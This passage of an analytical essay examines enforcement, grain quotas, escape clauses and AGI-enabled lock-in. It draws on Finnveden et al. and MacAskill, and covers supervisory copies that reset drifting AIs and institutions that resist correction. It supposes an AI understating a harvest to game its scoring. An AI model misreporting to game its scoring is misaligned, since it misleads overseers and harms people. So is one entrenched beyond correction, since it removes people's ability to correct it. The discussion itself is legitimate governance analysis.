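Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about physical enforcement. Davidson and colleagues imagine a state whose soldiers are machines, while Lian is concerned with states whose soldiers are people, and both could be right about different decades. Observing what happens when police or soldiers refuse an order during a major crackdown would reveal more about which situation a government is in than counting the cameras it buys. If a government with advanced surveillance had to back down, human enforcers would still be a real check, but they would no longer be one if it completed the crackdown with machines. Regimes have long used foreign militias when their own forces might refuse orders, so a regime that still relies on them probably cannot automate its force.

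A government that automated its police could still depend on human workers, and would then have reason to keep them alive and productive even if none of them could resist it. Economists could track this dependence by looking at where a government's revenue comes from and how that revenue changes when people stop working. If a long lockdown or a general strike sharply reduced employment but hardly affected output or revenue, the economic pressure to relent would be mostly gone. Governments funded mainly by oil offer an early comparison, although even they usually need people to run the rest of the economy.

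The two sides also disagree about how far rulers can trust data from a frightened public. Bad data would protect people only while the state had too few enforcers to act on every suspicion. With enough machines, a government that could not tell which families had grain could search them all. Growers might therefore fare worse under automated force and unreliable data together than either side predicts.

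A government could test its data by sending inspectors to a random sample of households, including some that the system had cleared, and comparing what they found with what the system had predicted. It could run this test both in districts with mild penalties and in districts with severe ones. If the system's error rate were no higher where penalties were severe, fear would not be distorting the data. Yang's results on censorship suggest that the rate would be higher. The test would work only if the inspectors could safely report that the system was wrong.

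## Whether fixing a goal also removes the option to give it up

A government that no longer had to fear protests, lost revenue or reluctant soldiers could still give up a goal if its own rules required it. This can be compatible with lock-in, which means fixing a goal or institution so that later people cannot, in practice, change it. A goal has several parts, and a government can fix some of them and leave the others open.

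### The parts of a goal

When a government sets a grain quota, it can fix the goal, the means its officials may use, the test for success, and the conditions under which they may stop trying.

| Part of the goal | One way to fix it | What can happen if the government leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| End | The district must deliver 100 tonnes a year | Leaders raise or lower the quota |
| Means | Officials may search barns but never houses | Officials search the houses once the barns are empty |
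| Test of success | A depot weighs the dried grain | Officials count wet grain, or count the same grain twice |
| Conditions for release | The quota lapses if the harvest is below 300 tonnes | Growers have to wait until the leaders change their minds |

Governments have often fixed a goal without fixing the means of reaching it. The No Child Left Behind Act required every student to be proficient but let each state choose its own test. Stalin's government set grain delivery quotas without fixing how they were to be met, and villages remained bound by them until the Politburo granted a release.

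Fixing the means can stop escalation even if the government never gives up the goal. Officials who may only search barns will collect 60 tonnes and report 40 missing every year. The growers are in most danger when a government fixes the goal and the test for meeting it but leaves the means open and provides no release. Officials then can't ask for less or pretend to have collected more, so they can only try harsher measures.

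### How AI could preserve a goal

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make it possible to fix a goal in great detail and pursue it for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

Written rules preserve only part of what their writers meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, the founders of an institution could store a whole artificial mind that had spent a long time learning what they wanted, and later generations could restart it and ask. Keeping copies in many places would protect it from local disasters, and comparing the copies would correct most errors. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, independently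 of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

The institution would also have to keep acting on the stored goal. An AI that learns from its work might gradually change its values, as people do. To prevent this, the institution could reset its working systems often, have less experienced copies supervise them, and restart the original mind to judge difficult cases.

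Human regimes have fallen to invasions, coups and disputes over succession. AI systems don't age, and loyal ones would not stage a coup. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such systems and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

They are more confident that developers could store the intended goal safely than that developers could give an AI exactly that goal and prevent every kind of drift. But they think this second task is easier here than for AI developers in general, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods. They argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

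The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Leaders would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it, and give the AGI enough power to do so. They would store copies of the original AGI and periodically reload one to check that its successors still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to replacing the American Supreme Court with "the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton", whose answers would be final. He isn't very confident that anything like this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

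### Writing the release into the goal

If AI can preserve a goal in that much detail, it can also preserve an escape clause, a provision written in advance that suspends a rule under stated conditions. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this when they write that the institution would pursue its values until something outside stopped it or "until the values in question imply that they should stop". They also suggest that it might be good to make an institution resist every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The American constitution includes an amendment procedure, so an AI that enforced it faithfully would have to enforce the amendments too.

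Suppose a government requires 100 tonnes a year from a district of 800 growers. It adds that if the harvest falls below 300 tonnes, the district owes only what is left after each grower keeps 200 kilograms and the farms keep 20 tonnes of seed. If the harvest is 240 tonnes, the growers keep 160 and the farms keep 20, so the AI collects 60 and stops. The government has relented, lowering its demand from 100 tonnes to 60 to spare the growers, without anyone having to make a new decision.

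A locked-in clause could protect the growers better than an ordinary one. The Politburo overruled Vladimir Ptukha's plan to leave peasants enough to eat, but it could not have overruled an AI that enforced such a plan against everyone, including its makers. However, leaders who thought Ptukha mistaken would never have agreed to the clause. So lock-in can preserve the option to relent only if the people who draft the goal want to keep that option.

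### What drafters cannot foresee

Even well-meaning drafters will miss some cases. Halac and Yared, who study rules on government borrowing, observe that fiscal constitutions cannot specify what to do after every possible shock. If China's government had promised in 2020 to end zero-COVID once 90 percent of people over 80 were fully vaccinated and boosted, it would have foreseen vaccines but not a variant that spread faster than the controls could stop it. Booster coverage in that age group was still far below 90 percent in November 2022, so the clause would have kept the policy in force as it became impossible to carry out.

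A stored mind is a partial answer, since it could apply the drafters' purpose to cases they had never considered. But it would have to learn about a new situation before judging it, and learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues ask how an institution could tell whether the mind's values had drifted or it was responding properly to new facts. One sign of drift they propose is that a less informed copy of the mind, after hearing a fair summary of what a better informed copy wants, is confident that the better informed copy has broken a rule the less informed one never wanted anyone to break. Another is that copies reach different verdicts when they hear the arguments in a different order.

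Checks like these could defeat an escape clause. Suppose an AI that has worked in the villages reports that the growers are starving and the quota should lapse. A supervising copy, which has seen only the quota and a short summary, decides the first AI has drifted and resets it. The institution then loses the system that knew most about the famine, as China's party lost honest cadres by labelling them rightists. In a similar scenario that doesn't involve famine, Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could use weak AI systems to recognise troubling arguments or information and avoid all further exposure to them.

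Some suspicion would be justified, because villagers who want a smaller quota have a reason to exaggerate their hunger. The institution therefore needs a rule for when its copies cannot agree. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could choose an option that is less than ideal but certainly not catastrophic. For a grain quota, this could mean that until someone has inspected the stores, the institution collects only a small amount that the growers can certainly spare.

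How developers score a release also matters. If a release counts as a failure, the AI has a reason to doubt every report of famine. But the AI may prefer an easy release to a difficult collection, and understate the harvest to get one, if a release counts as much as a full delivery. Developers could avoid both problems by having a separate system that isn't scored on deliveries decide whether the conditions for release hold.

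### The price of breaking a rule

Economists have studied escape clauses because governments often want to break their promises to keep prices stable. Once workers have agreed to wages based on such a promise, the government can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise, which makes labour cheaper. Workers who expect this ask for higher wages from the start, and the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. A strict rule against inflation solves this problem but prevents the central bank from helping in a crisis.

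In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise, which Mihov and Sibert (2002) describe in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and leaves him alone in normal times. But it keeps the power to override him at a fixed cost to itself, c, and it uses that power when

loss from keeping his policy − loss from overriding it > c

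The banker knows this, so in a severe crisis he has a reason to give way before the government acts. Lohmann showed that if the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the penalty for overriding him, this arrangement is better than giving full independence to a strict banker or to one who shares the public's preferences.

The same reasoning applies to a quota. Suppose that when the harvest is s tonnes below normal, keeping the quota does s²/100 more units of harm than suspending it, and that breaking its word does the government c units of harm. The government then suspends the quota once the harvest is more than 20 tonnes short if c is 4, 40 tonnes short if c is 16, and 80 tonnes short if c is 64. Complete lock-in makes c infinite, so the government keeps the quota however poor the harvest is.

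An escape clause changes this result because using it does not break the rule. Even if a government made the quota and its clause impossible to change, the quota would still lapse without penalty whenever the clause applied. But in a disaster the clause did not cover, the government would again be unable to stop. Penalising the shortfall, as an optimiser with a capped penalty weight does, avoids this particular problem because the optimiser weighs harm even in cases nobody listed.

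Lohmann's government chooses c, the cost of backing down, in advance, whereas the leaders in the historical cases raised it as they went along. Xi's government raised it by staking its reputation on zero-COVID, and Mao raised it by purging Peng Dehuai, since cutting the quotas afterwards would have looked like agreeing with him. The leaders relented late partly because the harm, or the damage to their own interests, first had to exceed the cost they had created. A ruler who ignores the growers' deaths also waits longer, because he leaves out most of the harm when deciding whether to relent.

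A high c can also discourage a government from committing at all. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, call the cost of going back on a promise a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments on exchange rates. Governments may be less cautious about a grain quota, since growers suffer most of the harm if the commitment is a mistake.

### The gold standard in wartime

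For much of the nineteenth century, several governments followed the gold standard, fixing the price of gold in their currencies and letting people exchange paper money for gold at that price. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the major countries understood this as a rule with an exception, much like an escape clause. A government could suspend the rule during a major war, when it needed to borrow and print money, as long as it restored the old price afterwards.

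Britain suspended the exchange of notes for gold in February 1797, when the country feared a French invasion and the Bank of England was running out of gold. People expected the suspension to last months, but it lasted 24 years. After the war ended in 1815, the authorities chose 1816 and then 1818 as dates for returning to gold, and each time the Bank asked for a delay. Parliament set a timetable in 1819, and Britain returned to gold at the old price in 1821. Bordo and Kydland regard the suspension as part of the rule but the delays after 1815 as departures from it.

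During its Civil War, the United States issued paper money that people could not exchange for gold, and it did not restore the exchange until 1879. The law that set this date passed Congress by one vote. Even so, investors accepted lower interest on bonds that paid in paper than on bonds that paid in gold, which suggests that they expected the paper to regain its value. *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* counts 38 suspensions, 24 of which ended with governments returning to gold without devaluing.

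These cases show that a goal can survive a suspension. Britain's return to gold in 1821 may have helped it borrow and issue more paper money in the First World War, because the public had seen the government keep its word. A ruler who fears that one lenient year will permanently destroy a quota may be wrong. But the other 14 suspensions did not end with a return at the old price, so the fear has some basis.

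The gold standard also had an unusually clear condition for suspending it, since everyone could see whether the country was at war. Bordo and Kydland note that a rule with many exceptions would be harder to understand and make people doubt that the government meant to obey it. They suggest that a practical rule may name only the most important exception. For a grain quota, that would probably be a failed harvest. Governments would still have to decide when the emergency was over, which Britain found difficult.

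### How much discretion to leave

A government that cannot list every exception could leave some decisions to people on the spot. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model the choice as a problem of saving. A person wants to save for later but knows she will be tempted to spend too much. If temptation were the only problem, she should fix her spending in advance. But a fixed plan would prevent her from using what she learns later, such as how badly she needs the money.

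Suppose her need for the money now, θ, will turn out to be either 0.8 or 1.2. Let β be the weight her tempted self gives to the future, where 1 means no temptation. The paper proves that when there are two possible needs, the best plan leaves her no choice if β is at or below the lower need divided by the higher one, which here is about 0.67. If β is above that, the best plan lets her spend more when her need is greater. When needs can vary continuously, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and under some conditions it sets only that minimum and leaves her free to choose any amount above it.

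Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, and find that a simple cap on spending can be best. For an official who values grain deliveries more than the growers do, a similar rule would cap what he may take and let him take less when he sees that a village is poor. The cap should not rise for officials who claim the most urgent need, because without it they would take more than the public would want, however great the true need.

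The compromise is necessary only because outsiders cannot check what the official knows. Amador and colleagues point out that if they could, a contract could depend directly on the facts. AI might help outsiders check. If satellites measured the harvest reliably, the law could set a quota for each harvest size and leave the official to judge only whether families had hidden grain.

### The case for a rule without exceptions

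The people a commitment is meant to restrain can abuse its escape clause. New Zealand's government may override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert object that nobody can define such conditions precisely, so an opportunistic government might invoke the clause when circumstances are not extreme.

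An escape clause can also do harm before anyone uses it. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991), the economist Maurice Obstfeld considers a government that has fixed its exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which cause unemployment for as long as the rate stays fixed. That unemployment gives the government a stronger reason to devalue. In one of his examples, the same political cost can produce either a 13.5 percent or a 44.6 percent chance of devaluation in each period, depending on what people expect. On his scale of damage, where zero is the best possible policy, the loss is 1.90 when people expect few devaluations, 2.16 under a rate that can never change, and 2.65 when people expect many.

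Grain quotas could produce a similar spiral. Villagers who expect the state to lower the quota after a poor delivery have a reason to hold grain back, which makes the delivery poor. Stalin's worry that talk of a cut would demoralise the collectors was reasonable, but it could not justify collecting grain from people who had none to spare. The spiral is weaker when a cut depends on something villagers cannot influence, such as rainfall or the crop visible in satellite images.

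The case for rigidity is strongest for promises that protect people. A state's promise never to torture prisoners except in an emergency does little to protect the people it arrests in one. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights as something people might want to fix for a very long time, and they argue that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from being locked in later. They also suggest that rival nations could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise. Neither nation could rely on such a system if the other could suspend it at will.

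These arguments give much less support to rigid quotas, because rights and quotas bind different people. The promise to exchange notes for gold restrained the government, so the government was tempted to suspend it too readily and restore it too late. A grain quota restrains the growers, and the government gains from keeping it in force, so the government is tempted to suspend it too late or not at all. The fear of abuse is therefore a good reason to make rights hard to suspend, but usually a poor reason to do the same for quotas.

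### Who could declare a goal infeasible

Someone has to decide whether the conditions for giving up the goal have been met. A ruler can act fastest, as the sudden end of zero-COVID showed. But he is also the most likely to be embarrassed by the decision, and he may depend on reports from frightened officials.

A court has less reason to defend the goal, as long as the ruler cannot dismiss its judges. But courts can be inconsistent. In February 1870 the US Supreme Court declared the laws behind the wartime paper money unconstitutional, and in May 1871 it reversed itself. In a coercive state, judges may take part in the campaign, as they did in Ukraine in 1932.

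A vote would give the growers a say, and Finnveden and colleagues think that even an institution no one could overthrow might let its people change it by voting. But a majority can still leave a minority to suffer, for example if most voters live in cities and eat the grain. Voting can also be slow. Before 1914, according to Bordo and Kydland, Sweden could change its laws on the gold standard only if parliament passed the same decision twice, with an election in between. Such a procedure protects a right well, but a famine could begin and end before the second vote.

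An AI could compare the quota with the harvest every day, and it would have no reputation to defend. But even if it could prove that a quota was infeasible, deciding whether to give up a feasible quota that was very harmful to fill would still be a political judgement. In MacAskill's scheme, the AI's interpretation is final, so if its makers gave it too strong an attachment to the quota, nobody could correct the mistake.

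A government could also let any one of several bodies suspend the quota. Suppose a court, an assembly and an AI would each independently recognise a famine 60 percent of the time. If any one of them can suspend the quota, the chance that it is suspended during a famine is 94 percent. If all three must agree, the chance is only 22 percent. The first rule also produces more false alarms. If each body wrongly declares a famine in 5 percent of normal years, the state will suspend the quota unnecessarily in about 14 percent of them. For a quota this is probably worth accepting, because the state loses only some grain in a needless suspension, whereas people die if a famine is missed. For a right, it would be better to require all three to agree.

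The calculation depends on the three bodies being independent. If one ruler appoints the judges, controls the assembly and chooses the data that the AI sees, all three will probably make the same mistake at the same time, and the chance of release could fall from 94 percent to about 60 percent. If they also fear him, the chance could be much lower.
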